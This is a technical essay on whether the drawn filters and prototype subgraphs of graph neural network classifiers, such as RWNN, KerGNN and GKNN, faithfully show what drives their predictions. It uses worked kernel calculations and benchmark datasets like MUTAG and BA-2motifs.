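# Interpreting the learned filters and prototype subgraphs of graph classifiers

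## Graph classifiers, filters, prototypes and the question of what they reveal

A graph classifier assigns a class to a whole graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between them. For example, it may classify a molecule as "mutagenic". Most graph classifiers compute their answers through layers of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, but a smaller family contains parts that people can draw. Some of these models use graph filters, which are small graphs that the model compares with each input and whose edges and node features change during training. Others use prototypes, which are learned reference points for a class. A prototype is usually a vector, and the model's designers display it as a subgraph. Both kinds of drawing are meant to show what the model responds to. Whether they do depends on every step between the drawing and the predicted class.

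### A molecule as two matrices

Nitromethane, CH₃NO₂, makes a convenient small graph. Molecule datasets usually turn atoms into nodes and bonds into edges, though Morris, Kriege and colleagues (2020), in *TUDataset*, a description of more than 120 graph datasets, note that some give hydrogen atoms nodes of their own and some do not. Without the hydrogens, four atoms remain, and the nitrogen has a bond to each of the other three. In the order C, N, O, O the molecule becomes

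$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&1\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever a bond joins two atoms. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ describes one atom, with a 1 in the column for its element, here carbon, nitrogen or oxygen. The order of the atoms is arbitrary, so a usable classifier has to give the same output however they are numbered. A graph classifier is trained on many such pairs of matrices, each with a class label, and learns to predict the label from the pair.

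Most graph classifiers use message passing. In each round, every node sums or averages its neighbours' feature vectors and uses the result to update its own. For example, if the nitrogen of nitromethane adds its neighbours' rows of $X$ to its own, it gets $(1,1,2)$, for one carbon, one nitrogen and two oxygens. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ steps of it. A readout then pools the node vectors into one and passes it through a small neural network to produce the class.

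The learning happens in a weight matrix $W$ that mixes these numbers. In the graph convolutional network, a standard message-passing model, one layer computes

$$X'=\sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}XW\right),\qquad \tilde A=A+I,$$

where $\tilde D$ holds the node degrees in $\tilde A$ and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry. As Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, set it out, $W$ has one row per input feature and one column per output feature. For nitromethane with 16 output features that makes 3 rows and 16 columns, and the same $W$ would serve a molecule of forty atoms. No entry of $W$ refers to a pair of atoms, so it contains no bonds to draw. Deeper layers often have a square $W$, which one could plot as a network, but the nodes of that network would be feature channels.

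In *Random Walk Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis found it odd that networks for graphs had no graphs among their parameters. Their model contains trainable "hidden graphs", each with its own adjacency matrix and feature matrix, and compares them with the input by counting the walks they have in common. The closest earlier work, by Lei and colleagues in 2017, had already built networks around graph kernels, functions that score the similarity of two graphs as an inner product of their features. But it compared inputs with rows of parameter matrices, and Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis objected that such rows do not always correspond to any graph. They call their own model highly interpretable because anyone can plot its hidden graphs after training, though they also write that explanation was a by-product of learning and not their main aim. Their training procedure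 rewards correct classification and does not reward a filter for resembling a structure that a chemist would recognise.

### What message passing cannot separate

Ordinary message passing can distinguish two graphs only if a colouring test that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968 can also distinguish them. The test, called 1-WL, checks whether two graphs might be the same graph with its nodes renumbered. Every node starts with the same colour, or with a colour for its label. In each round, a node takes a new colour that depends on its old colour and on the multiset of its neighbours' colours (which colours occur and how often). Two nodes get the same new colour only if both match. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. If the counts still match when further rounds no longer split any colour, the test is inconclusive.

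*KerGNNs* (Feng, You and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the inconclusive case with a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. In the first round every node finds two neighbours of its own colour, so all twelve nodes take the same new colour, and later rounds change nothing. The graph convolutional formula above gives the same result. If every node starts with the same feature row $x$, each row of $\tilde A$ has three 1s, which the normalisation turns into thirds, so every node ends up with $\sigma(xW)$. A readout that sums over nodes then gives $6\,\sigma(xW)$ for both graphs. Feng and colleagues take the general theorem from work of 2018 and 2019: standard message-passing networks cannot separate any two graphs that 1-WL fails to separate.

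To fix this, they compare each filter with the subgraph around a node, meaning the node, its neighbours and any edges among them. A node's two neighbours are connected in a triangle but not in a hexagon, so the comparison can give different results for the two.

The limit also applies to pictures of prototypes, because prototype models generally run on a message-passing backbone. A prototype displayed as a hexagon may suggest that the model can tell a six-membered ring from two triangles, even though its backbone cannot.

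### Four datasets that recur

MUTAG, the oldest of the four, holds 188 aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* (*Shift Aggregate Extract Networks*, 2017). Its graphs average 17.93 nodes and 19.79 edges, with seven node labels (*Dynamics Based Features For Graph Classification*, 2017). *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses the name "MUTAG" for a different set of 4,337 molecules, which other papers call Mutagenicity. Luo, Cheng and colleagues saw carbon rings in both classes of that larger set and concluded that rings do not discriminate, so they treated the groups NO₂ and NH₂ as the mark of a mutagen.

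If every compound in the 188-compound set is an aromatic or heteroaromatic nitro compound, then every one contains a ring and a nitro group, so the mere presence of either cannot separate the classes, though their number or arrangement might. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, cite the original 1991 chemistry paper as finding that mutagenicity tends to be higher in molecules with at least three fused rings. When Feng and colleagues trained filters on MUTAG, most of the filters contained rings, which they took to suggest that carbon rings matter for the mutagenic effect. That may be so, but a filter could also contain a ring because nearly every compound in the data does.

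Luo and colleagues introduced BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset. Each graph starts as a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph that grows by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. A motif, a small subgraph that defines the class, is then attached. Half the graphs get a five-node cycle and half get a "house", a square with a triangular roof. The house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so a picture of a five-node ring fits both classes.

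In this dataset, the number of edges in a graph almost determines its class. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks Enabling* (2026) reports 1,000 graphs with averages of 25 nodes and 25.49 edges. A connected graph on 25 nodes needs at least 24 edges, and each further edge closes a cycle. The five-node cycle accounts for one extra edge and the house for two, an average of 1.5, which is almost exactly the surplus. The random part must therefore be close to a tree, so graphs with the cycle have about 25 edges and graphs with the house about 26. This is derived from published averages, and the table of Luo and colleagues implies slightly more edges, about 25.7 per graph if it counts each edge in both directions. Even so, a classifier could plausibly score very well here without containing anything like a house detector.

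Azzolin and colleagues built BAMultiShapes so that the class depends on combinations of motifs. It has 1,000 Barabási–Albert graphs with houses, grids and wheels attached. Graphs with exactly two of the three motifs belong to class 1, and graphs with none, one or all three belong to class 0. A drawing of a house therefore does not identify the class by itself, since houses occur in both classes. Even with perfect detectors for all three motifs, the task needs a nonlinear readout, because adding up the detections with fixed weights cannot separate the classes. Give house, grid and wheel the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, and predict class 1 when the sum for the motifs present exceeds a threshold $t$. The plain graph scores 0, so $t\ge 0$. The graph with all three must stay in class 0, so $a+b+c\le t$. Each pair must exceed $t$, and adding up the three pairs gives $2(a+b+c)>3t$. Together these require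 $2t>3t$, which is impossible for $t\ge 0$.

REDDIT-BINARY contains 2,000 graphs of real online discussion threads, in which nodes are users and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. The task is to separate discussion forums (TrollXChromosomes and atheism) from question-and-answer forums (IAmA and AskReddit). The graphs are large, averaging 429.63 nodes and 497.75 edges. The nodes carry no labels, so some models use each node's degree as its feature. One such model is KerGNN, by Feng and colleagues, who mention star patterns as the typical local structure. Stars are plausible where one person answers many others, but the threads contain no planted motif, and the dataset has no ground truth to check this against.

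### Three questions for a picture

Suppose a paper prints a filter containing a ring from a MUTAG classifier and offers it as a model-level explanation, a structure that supposedly describes what the model has learned overall. An instance-level explanation would instead mark the part of one molecule that supposedly caused its prediction. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) draws this distinction and counts both filters and prototypes as model-level explanations.

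A drawing of a filter usually leaves out part of what determines the filter's response, which is the kernel score between the filter and the input graph or one neighbourhood in it. Feng and colleagues prune weak edges before they plot a filter and show node importance by size, which reduces a feature vector to one number. They also cap filters at eight nodes, and they match a ring in a filter to six-membered carbon rings while warning that the filter's ring need not have six members. A drawing is at best a partial description of a filter if filters with the same drawing can respond differently, or if filters with different drawings can respond identically.

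A filter's response may have little effect on the predicted class even when the picture of the filter is exact, because the readout may give the response almost no weight or cancel it against another filter's. In the hidden-graph model, all the responses go into a fully connected neural network, and the picture of a single filter does not show how that network uses them.

We can check whether the structure matches what distinguishes the classes in BA-2motifs and BAMultiShapes, because these datasets were built with known class differences. For MUTAG we have only partial chemical knowledge to check against, and for REDDIT-BINARY only a reader's sense of how Reddit threads work.

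An accurate picture of a classifier may not match the motif planted in the data. If a classifier solves BA-2motifs by something equivalent to counting edges, an accurate picture of it would show no house. Another model might have a perfect house among its filters but a readout that ignores it, so the house would not explain its predictions.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual terms for this gap come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible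 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would trust it without good reason. For a graph classifier, a faithful picture shows what the prediction depends on, whether or not the picture looks sensible.

Models whose parts can be drawn still need their interpretability tested. Jacovi and Goldberg hold claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" to the same standards as explanations added to a finished model. Their example is attention weights, which many researchers accepted as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict, but this leaves open how to measure those degrees.

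Graph papers often use "plausibility" more narrowly. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) measures it as agreement between the nodes that an explanation highlights and a planted pattern. It argues separately that its explanations are faithful, because the reported contributions add up exactly to the model's score. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) holds that faithfulness is harder to establish than plausibility because real data rarely come with a known correct explanation. This seems to misidentify the difficulty. A known explanation records what a model ought to use, so having one for every dataset would still not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with such human-provided labels for this reason.

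Proszewska and Siddharth found that ProtGNN, a prototype model, classified BA-2motifs with 100% accuracy, yet the nodes its explanations highlighted overlapped the planted motifs by only 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The model may rely on something other than the motif, since the edge counts would make that possible, or it may use the motif while the highlighting method describes it badly. The overlap score does not distinguish between these possibilities.

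## Filters compared with the input by counting common walks

A walk in a graph goes from node to node along edges and may revisit nodes and edges. Its length is the number of steps. Nitromethane, for example, contains the length-2 walks C–N–O and O–N–O. A random walk kernel scores two graphs by the number of walks they have in common. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis's hidden-graph model, RWNN, uses such a kernel to compute its filter responses, and so does KerGNN. A filter affects the prediction only through these walk counts, whatever shape it has when drawn.

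### The product graph and the kernel

Both models count common walks with the direct product graph. Take a filter with $c$ nodes and an input with $n$ nodes. Their product graph has $cn$ nodes, one for each pair of a filter node and an input node. Two pairs share an edge if their filter nodes share an edge in the filter and their input nodes share an edge in the input, so one step in the product graph is a step in both graphs at once. If $A_\times$ is the adjacency matrix of the product graph, the entry of $A_\times^p$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of walks of length $p$ from pair $i$ to pair $j$. The $P$-step random walk kernel adds up these counts over all lengths up to $P$:

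$$k(G,G')=\sum_{p=0}^{P}\lambda_p\sum_{i,j}\left[A_\times^p\right]_{ij},$$

where the positive weights $\lambda_p$ set how much each length contributes.

The classical version for labelled graphs leaves out every pair whose labels differ, as Lee, Zhao and Akoglu (2024), in *Descriptive Kernel Convolution Network with Improved Random Walk Kernel*, explain. Two walks then match only if their labels agree at every step. This works for chemical elements but not for real-valued node features, and a network needs real-valued features if it is to adjust them gradually in training. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis therefore keep all the pairs and give each one a similarity score. If the rows of $Z$ hold the filter's node features and the rows of $X$ hold the input's, then $ZX^\top$ contains the inner product for every pair. Stacking its columns gives a vector $s$ with one entry per pair, and the kernel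 for walks of length exactly $p$ becomes

$$k^{(p)}=s^\top A_\times^p\,s=\sum_{i,j}s_i s_j\left[A_\times^p\right]_{ij},\qquad s=\mathrm{vec}(ZX^\top).$$

Each common walk now counts in proportion to the similarity of the pair where it starts and the pair where it ends.

### A two-atom filter

Consider a filter that consists of two carbon atoms, 1 and 2, joined by an edge. Compare it with an input that also has two joined atoms, $a$ and $b$. The product graph has the four nodes $1a$, $2a$, $1b$ and $2b$ and only two edges, $1a$–$2b$ and $2a$–$1b$. In that order,

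$$A_\times=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\\0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both input atoms are carbon, all four pairs match and $s=(1,1,1,1)^\top$. The response for $p=0$ is $s^\top s=4$, the number of matching pairs. For $p=1$ it is $s^\top A_\times s=4$, because a walk can cross each of the two product edges in either direction.

Now let $b$ be nitrogen. The filter's carbons match $a$ but not $b$, so $s=(1,1,0,0)^\top$. The response for $p=0$ drops to 2. For $p=1$ it is 0, because every edge of the product graph joins a pair containing $a$ to a pair containing $b$. The length-0 response therefore counts carbons, and the length-1 response distinguishes a C–C bond from a C–N bond.

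A larger response does not always mean a closer resemblance. If every node is carbon, every walk in the filter matches every walk of the same length in the input, so the kernel multiplies the two counts. A path of three carbons has six walks of length 2 and a triangle has twelve. A path-shaped filter therefore scores $6\times6=36$ against a path, while a triangular filter scores $12\times6=72$ against the same path because it has more walks.

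### Walks that match only at their ends

The formula for $k^{(p)}$ compares two walks only by their end nodes. If the filter is again the path of three carbons and the input is C–N–C, four of the input's length-2 walks start and end on carbon. The response is therefore $6\times4=24$, although all four walks pass through a nitrogen, which the filter does not contain. A kernel that compared every node would give 0.

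Lee and colleagues pointed out this flaw in RWNN's kernel. Their corrected version multiplies each edge of the product graph by the similarities at both of its ends before taking the power, $\mathbf 1^\top(ss^\top\odot A_\times)^p\mathbf 1$, where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. One mismatched node then removes the whole walk. KerGNN has the same problem. Feng and colleagues define its kernel by a recursion that includes the similarity at every step, but calculate it with the formula that uses only the similarities at the ends of the walk. With one-hot features, the recursion and the formula agree for lengths 0 and 1 but begin to differ at length 2.

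Lee and colleagues also tested how this affects the filters. Without a classification task, they trained filters to maximise their total response to a collection of graphs, which should make the filters resemble patterns common in the collection. In one test the collection was 100 bipartite graphs with a different colour on each side, and the single filter had to become a four-node core or a three-armed star with the right colours. When they trained only on the longest walks, RWNN's kernel never found the pattern with walks of length 2 and always found it with walks of length 3. Two steps in such a graph always lead back to the starting colour, so the ends of a length-2 walk carry no information about the colour of its middle node. The corrected kernel succeeded at both lengths.

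A harder dataset contained 100 chains of triangles with two recurring colour patterns. RWNN's kernel recovered neither pattern in any run with two, three or four filters, and it often gave all the nodes of a filter the same colour. The corrected kernel, with an added penalty for similarity between filters, recovered both patterns in 44% of runs with two filters and 74% of runs with four.

Correcting the kernel barely changes classification accuracy. Lee and colleagues put the corrected kernel into KerGNN and compared the two versions on ten datasets. Accuracy rose on eight, by about one percentage point at most, and fell on the other two. On MUTAG it rose from 81.9% to 83.0%, well within the spread between test folds. A model can evidently classify about as well with a kernel that fails to recover simple patterns, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the filters depict anything.

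### RWNN

RWNN compares each filter with the whole input graph. A filter with $c$ nodes has a trainable matrix $W$ of edge weights and a trainable feature matrix $Z$. The implementation allows only undirected filters without self-loops, which leaves $c(c-1)/2$ free edge weights, or 15 for a filter with six nodes. A ReLU then replaces the negative entries of $W$ with zero. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis added it to make the filters easier to interpret, since a negative edge weight is hard to read in a picture.

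The model computes $k^{(p)}$ for every filter and every length from 0 to $P$ and passes all the responses to a fully connected network, which outputs the class. It never has to build the product graph, which would have 900 nodes for a six-node filter and an input of 150. The same number comes from summing the entries of

$$\left(ZX^\top\right)\odot\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(W)^p\,Z\,X^\top A^p\right),$$

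where $A$ is the input's adjacency matrix. Every operation here has a gradient, so the training procedure can trace a classification error back to individual edge weights and node features and adjust them by gradient descent, together with the weights of the final network.

On real datasets, a one-layer network first transforms the input's node features. The filter's features are then in the transformed space, so a row of $Z$ no longer stands for an element such as carbon.

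### The five planted motifs

To show that the filters were readable, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis built five synthetic datasets of 1,000 graphs each. Every graph starts as an Erdős–Rényi random graph with 100 to 200 nodes, in which any two nodes share an edge with probability 0.1. They then attached a motif to each graph in the positive class, and a small random graph with as many nodes and edges as the motif to each graph in the negative class. Depending on the dataset, the motif is a caveman graph (here four triangles), a cycle, a grid, a ladder or a star. Each node of the motif or small random graph connects to each node of the large graph with probability 0.05.

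Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis trained a separate classifier for each of five datasets, with eight filters of six nodes, walks of up to three steps and no node features. They trained for 50 passes over the data, kept the version with the best validation accuracy and drew its filters with their edge weights. The main figure shows two filters per dataset. The caveman filters each contain two triangles, and the cycle filters contain long cycles. In the star filters, some nodes have more connections than others. The grid and ladder filters contain four-node cycles, the main building block of both motifs. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis claim only that filters and motifs "share some similar properties", and they give no accuracy for these classifiers.

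The kernel itself is a reason to doubt that these resemblances mean much. Without node features, every entry of $s$ is 1, and the response at length $p$ is the number of length-$p$ walks in the input multiplied by the weighted number in the filter. (This follows from the published formula, but Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis do not discuss it.) The eight filters therefore give the final network the same few walk counts for each input, rescaled by each filter, and filters of quite different shapes can have identical responses. With walks of up to three steps, there are at most four counts, for lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3.

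Those totals do not show whether a graph contains a triangle. A hexagon and two separate triangles both have 6, 12, 24 and 48 walks of these lengths, so RWNN without node features cannot distinguish them, and neither can ordinary message passing. The caveman classifier therefore did not detect triangles as such. Triangles would not have helped much anyway, because a random graph with 150 nodes and edge probability 0.1 already has about 550 of them on average, in both classes.

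Some of the resemblances would also occur by chance. Any graph with six nodes and at least eight edges contains a four-node cycle, whatever data produced it. Readers of a weighted drawing have to decide which faint edges to count. A fair test would have compared the trained filters with untrained ones, or asked people who did not know the motifs to match filters to datasets.

### KerGNN

Feng and colleagues wanted a model with several layers, which RWNN's comparison with the whole graph does not allow. KerGNN instead compares each filter with the neighbourhood $G_v$ of each node $v$, which by default extends one step from $v$. The response of filter $i$ in layer $l$ becomes one entry in the node's new feature vector:

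$$\phi_{l,i}(v)=K\!\left(G_v,H_i^{(l)}\right).$$

A layer with 32 filters turns every node's features into 32 responses. The next layer takes these as input and compares them with its own filters. Neighbourhoods in a graph differ in size, so Feng and colleagues set a maximum number of nodes, drop the more distant neighbours when a neighbourhood exceeds it, and pad smaller ones with zeros. They liken this procedure to the way a convolutional network slides a filter over the patches of an image.

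To classify the graph, the model sums the feature vectors over all nodes, layer by layer, and joins the sums into one vector:

$$\Phi(G)=\mathrm{concat}\Big(\sum_{v}\phi_l(v)\;\Big|\;l=0,1,\dots,L\Big).$$

The list starts at $l=0$, the input itself. For a molecule with one-hot features, the readout therefore also receives the number of atoms of each element, which doesn't pass through any filter. The filters may not reflect everything the model uses.

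The "deep" random walk kernel adds a trainable weight for each pair of nodes:

$$K(G,G')=\sum_{v}\sum_{v'}w_{(v,v')}\,k_{\text{base}}(v,v').$$

Here $k_{\text{base}}(v,v')$ covers the common walks that start from the pair $(v,v')$, and $w_{(v,v')}$ scales them. These weights belong to neither the adjacency matrix nor the feature matrix of a filter, so they don't appear in a drawing of the filter. They can affect accuracy considerably. Feng and colleagues report that, with two layers, the deep kernel raised accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8% on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, and from 82.0% to 89.5% on REDDIT-BINARY. On DD, a set of proteins, it lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 77.0%.

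### From matrices to a drawing

Feng and colleagues apply a ReLU to a KerGNN filter's trained adjacency matrix to prune unimportant edges before they draw the filter. The drawing uses both the size and the colour of each node, and the colour represents a relative attribute value between 0 and 1.

A ReLU removes negative edges, whether or not they are important. RWNN applies it inside the model, so its drawing and its kernel use the same matrix. Feng and colleagues describe the ReLU as a step in drawing the filter, and they define the filter's adjacency matrix with no restriction on sign. If one of their trained filters has strongly negative edges, the drawing omits them, even though they lower the response and could be among the most important edges in the filter.

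The size and colour of a node in the picture do not identify a chemical element, so a chemist cannot tell whether a ring of coloured dots is a ring of carbons. KerGNN can apply a linear map to the input features before the first layer, and from the second layer on, a filter's features refer to the responses of the layer below. A node in such a filter might represent something like "high response to filter 7, low response to filter 12".

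### Rings in the MUTAG filters

After training on MUTAG, Feng and colleagues drew ring-shaped filters with at most eight nodes each. Some contain small connected rings, which they compare to fused carbon rings. They say KerGNN matches the rings in its filters to carbon rings in the molecules, which "indicates the importance of carbon rings in the mutagenic effect". They used MUTAG only for the pictures and left it out of their accuracy comparison because they considered 188 graphs too few for cross-validation.

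A carbon ring does not make a compound a mutagen, even together with a nitro group. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, a method for generating graphs that a trained classifier scores highly for some class, describe carbon rings as common to both MUTAG classes and a larger number of NO₂ groups as typical of the mutagens. Nitrobenzene, a single ring with a nitro group, is not mutagenic according to *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, a collection from a task force of Japanese pharmaceutical manufacturers. Five of the nine nitrobenzenes in that collection were not mutagenic either.

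The number of rings does matter, given the 1991 finding about three or more fused rings. That study's abstract, reproduced in the web note *GNNExplainer on MUTAG Dataset*, covers ring systems from benzene to coronene and names hydrophobicity and the energy of the lowest unoccupied molecular orbital as the main determinants of mutagenic activity. In *Structural features of nitroaromatics that determine mutagenic activity in Salmonella typhimurium*, activity increased with size as researchers added five- and six-membered rings to nitrobenzene. A filter with connected rings might reflect this, but only if its response separates the classes, which a picture of the filter cannot show.

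A classifier could also use the number of rings without having any ring in its filters. In a connected graph, the number of independent rings is the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus one, which is $19.79-17.93+1=2.86$ for the average MUTAG molecule. Walks of length 0 and 1 are enough to count nodes and edges. RWNN's results fit this possibility. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis report 89.2% accuracy on MUTAG with walks of at most one step, 88.1% with two steps and 88.6% with three. The differences are too small to rank the three versions, but the longer walks brought no gain.

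A more basic problem with the idea that KerGNN's filters match carbon rings is that, with the default neighbourhood, the model never compares a filter with a carbon ring. An atom in a six-membered ring has two neighbours within the ring, so its neighbourhood contains at most three atoms of that ring. An atom where two rings meet has only three neighbours, arranged as a star around it. The first layer can compare a filter with a complete six-membered ring only if the neighbourhood extends three steps from the central atom, the largest setting that Feng and colleagues tried in their parameter search.

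Feng and colleagues support their reading with a second set of pictures, which colour the atoms of each molecule by their output values. Carbons where rings connect ranked as most important, followed by carbons attached to other groups of atoms and then the remaining ring carbons. Atoms in the attached groups were always less important than the ring carbons. The kernel would produce the same ranking with a filter that has no ring. If every node of the filter has the carbon feature and the model has one layer with default neighbourhoods, each response is a constant that depends on the filter, multiplied by one of the counts in this table. The counts follow from the kernel formula and are not published results.

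| Atom | Its neighbours | Carbons ($p=0$) | Carbon-to-carbon steps ($p=1$) | Two-step walks from carbon to carbon ($p=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon where two rings connect | C, C, C | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Ring carbon with a nitro group | C, C, N | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Other ring carbon | C, C | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Nitrogen of the nitro group | C, O, O | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Oxygen of the nitro group | N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

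Once the model counts two-step walks, the ranking matches the one Feng and colleagues observed. This holds for any shape of filter with positive edge weights, including a single edge between two carbons. The trained filters may well be more complicated, but the pictures of the molecules are not independent evidence for the ring interpretation, because the ranking follows from how many neighbours an atom has and how many of them are carbons.

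Lee and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how well filters trained with these kernels reproduce rings. They trained one filter on 100 identical copies of a six-node ring with coloured nodes, again to maximise its response, and measured the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the learned graph into the true one. With RWNN's kernel, the distance averaged 5.25 even when they ignored the colours, for a ring with only six edges. The corrected kernel with additional structural features reduced it to 4.82. The filter was not trained for classification, so the result doesn't explain how KerGNN's MUTAG filters came to have rings, but it suggests that a ring in the data need not produce a ring in the filter.

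### Stars in the REDDIT-BINARY filters

Feng and colleagues found that the filters they trained on REDDIT-BINARY tend to look like stars. They take the contrast with the MUTAG rings as a sign that filters reveal what is characteristic of a dataset. But knowing what is characteristic of the whole dataset does not tell us what separates discussion forums from question-and-answer forums, which is the classifier's task.

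Star-shaped filters would be expected from the neighbourhoods alone. A node and its direct neighbours form a star whenever no two of the neighbours have replied to each other. The average thread has only about 16% more edges than users, so most neighbourhoods in either kind of forum are probably stars or close to it. A question-and-answer thread may have larger stars, with one person replying to a hundred others, but KerGNN caps the neighbourhood size, and the largest cap that Feng and colleagues tried was 30 nodes. The model still receives the size of a larger star through the node features, since each node's feature in this dataset is its degree. A classifier could then separate large hubs from small ones by the feature of a single node, and the star shape in the drawing would contribute little to the classification.

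## Filters learned by discrete edits or by matching nodes

A walk can go back and forth along a single bond. The walk a–b–a–b does this and has length 3, so a filter of two joined carbons shares length-3 walks with a chain of four carbons. In *Disentangled Graph Representation Based on Substructure-Aware Graph Optimal Matching Kernel Convolutional Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that such revisits make graphs look more alike than they are. They also object that walk kernels compare every part of one graph with every part of the other and add up all the similarities, even those between parts that do not correspond. As a result, a triangular filter can score 72 against a path of three carbons when a path-shaped filter scores only 36.

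Three models change how a filter is compared with the input. GKNN, from *Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (Cosmo, Minello and colleagues, 2021), can use any graph kernel but mostly uses one that compares node colours. RWK+CN, which Lee and colleagues built around their corrected kernel, keeps the walks but checks every node on them. GOMKCN, by Wang and colleagues, pairs each node of the input with one node of the filter. The table compares their scores for the same two filters against the path of three carbons, calculated from the published formulas rather than taken from published results.

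| Kernel | Path filter | Triangular filter |
|---|---|---|
| Walk kernel, length 2 | 36 | 72 |
| RWK+CN, length 2 | 36 | 72 |
| GKNN's colour kernel, one round | 14 | 12 |
| GOMKCN, one level | 6 | 4.7 |

RWK+CN gives the same scores as the old kernel because every node here is a carbon, so there are no mismatches to detect.

### GKNN: filters with whole edges

Like KerGNN, GKNN compares each filter, or "structural mask", with the neighbourhood $G_v$ of each node. Its usual kernel is the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which runs the 1-WL colouring on both graphs and counts the pairs of nodes that share a colour:

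$$K(G,M)=\sum_{r}\sum_{c}n_r^{G}(c)\,n_r^{M}(c).$$

Here $n_r^G(c)$ is the number of nodes in $G$ with colour $c$ after round $r$. A path of three carbons and a triangle of three carbons have nine matching pairs of nodes before the first round. After one round, a node's colour reflects how many neighbours it has. The path has one node with two neighbours and the triangle has three, which adds three pairs for a total of 12. Comparing the path with itself instead adds five pairs for a total of 14.

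This kernel does not always give the highest score to the filter with the right shape. With one round, a path of five carbons scores 40 against a ring of five but only 38 against itself. A hexagonal filter also responds exactly twice as strongly as a triangular one to any input without node labels, because the colouring cannot tell their nodes apart and the hexagon has twice as many. Cosmo and colleagues acknowledge this in their theoretical argument, where the response peaks for any filter that is "fractionally equivalent" to the input, meaning that 1-WL cannot separate the two.

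Colour counts change in jumps, so gradient descent cannot adjust an edge of the filter directly. Cosmo and colleagues therefore turn each filter $M_i$ into a probability distribution over graphs. Every possible edge $e$ has a probability $\theta_e$ of being present, and every node has a probability for each label. The response is the average kernel score over this distribution,

$$z_i(v)=\mathbb E_{G\sim M_i}\left[K(G,G_v)\right].$$

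Because the edges are independent, the derivative with respect to $\theta_e$ is the average score with the edge minus the average score without it. Computing it exactly would take too long, so the model estimates it from the most probable graph, which contains every edge with $\theta_e>0.5$, and from some of the graphs that differ from it by one edge. Three sampled graphs per step were enough in the experiments.

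Training therefore works by trying out edits. If $M_i'$ is the most probable graph after adding or removing one edge, the chain rule gives the approximate effect of that edit on the loss:

$$\Delta L\approx\sum_v\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i(v)}\left[K(M_i',G_v)-K(M_i,G_v)\right].$$

This form is derived for probabilities close to 0 or 1. If $\Delta L$ is negative, training moves $\theta_e$ towards the edit, which takes effect once $\theta_e$ crosses 0.5. Proszewska and Siddharth describe the 2021 model as going further, keeping its filters as discrete graphs throughout and using a training method called "Discrete Randomised Descent".

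The probabilities settle close to 0 or 1 during training, and Cosmo and colleagues then use only the most probable graph to classify new inputs. They draw that same graph, so the drawing of a first-layer filter shows the edges and labels that the kernel uses, without pruning. In a second layer, a node's label is the number of a first-layer filter, which the model samples in proportion to the responses. A reader has to look up that filter to know what the label means.

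### The Jensen-Shannon term

Cosmo and colleagues noticed that different filters could give similar responses at the same node. To discourage this, they scale each filter's responses to add up to 1 over the nodes of a graph, which gives a distribution $P_i$, and add a term to the loss:

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\mathrm{JSD}}=-H\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}P_i\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(P_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The term is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart distributions are. It is low when each filter responds at a few nodes and different filters respond at different nodes. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, accuracy improved when they used it.

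The term can stop a model from learning the same detector twice. It does not affect the choice between two drawings that would give the same response, such as the hexagon and the triangle, whose responses match up to a factor of two. It also rewards filters that concentrate their response on a small part of the graph, so a bright patch on a picture of an input is partly due to the training objective, although the objective does not determine where the patch falls.

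### What GKNN's filters looked like

In the simplest test, Cosmo and colleagues trained GKNN to separate two six-node graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish. One is a pair of triangles joined by an edge and the other is a two-by-three grid. The model had a single filter, limited to three nodes in one run and four in another, and the filter became a triangle both times.

Only four connected graphs have three nodes or fewer, so the first run had few filters to choose from. A single edge would also have separated the joined triangles from the grid. With one round of colouring and responses summed over all nodes, an edge scores 44 for the joined triangles and 68 for the grid, while a triangle scores 108 and 72. Training found the triangle, which has the wider gap between scores, but a reader who saw an edge instead would have had no reason to think of triangles.

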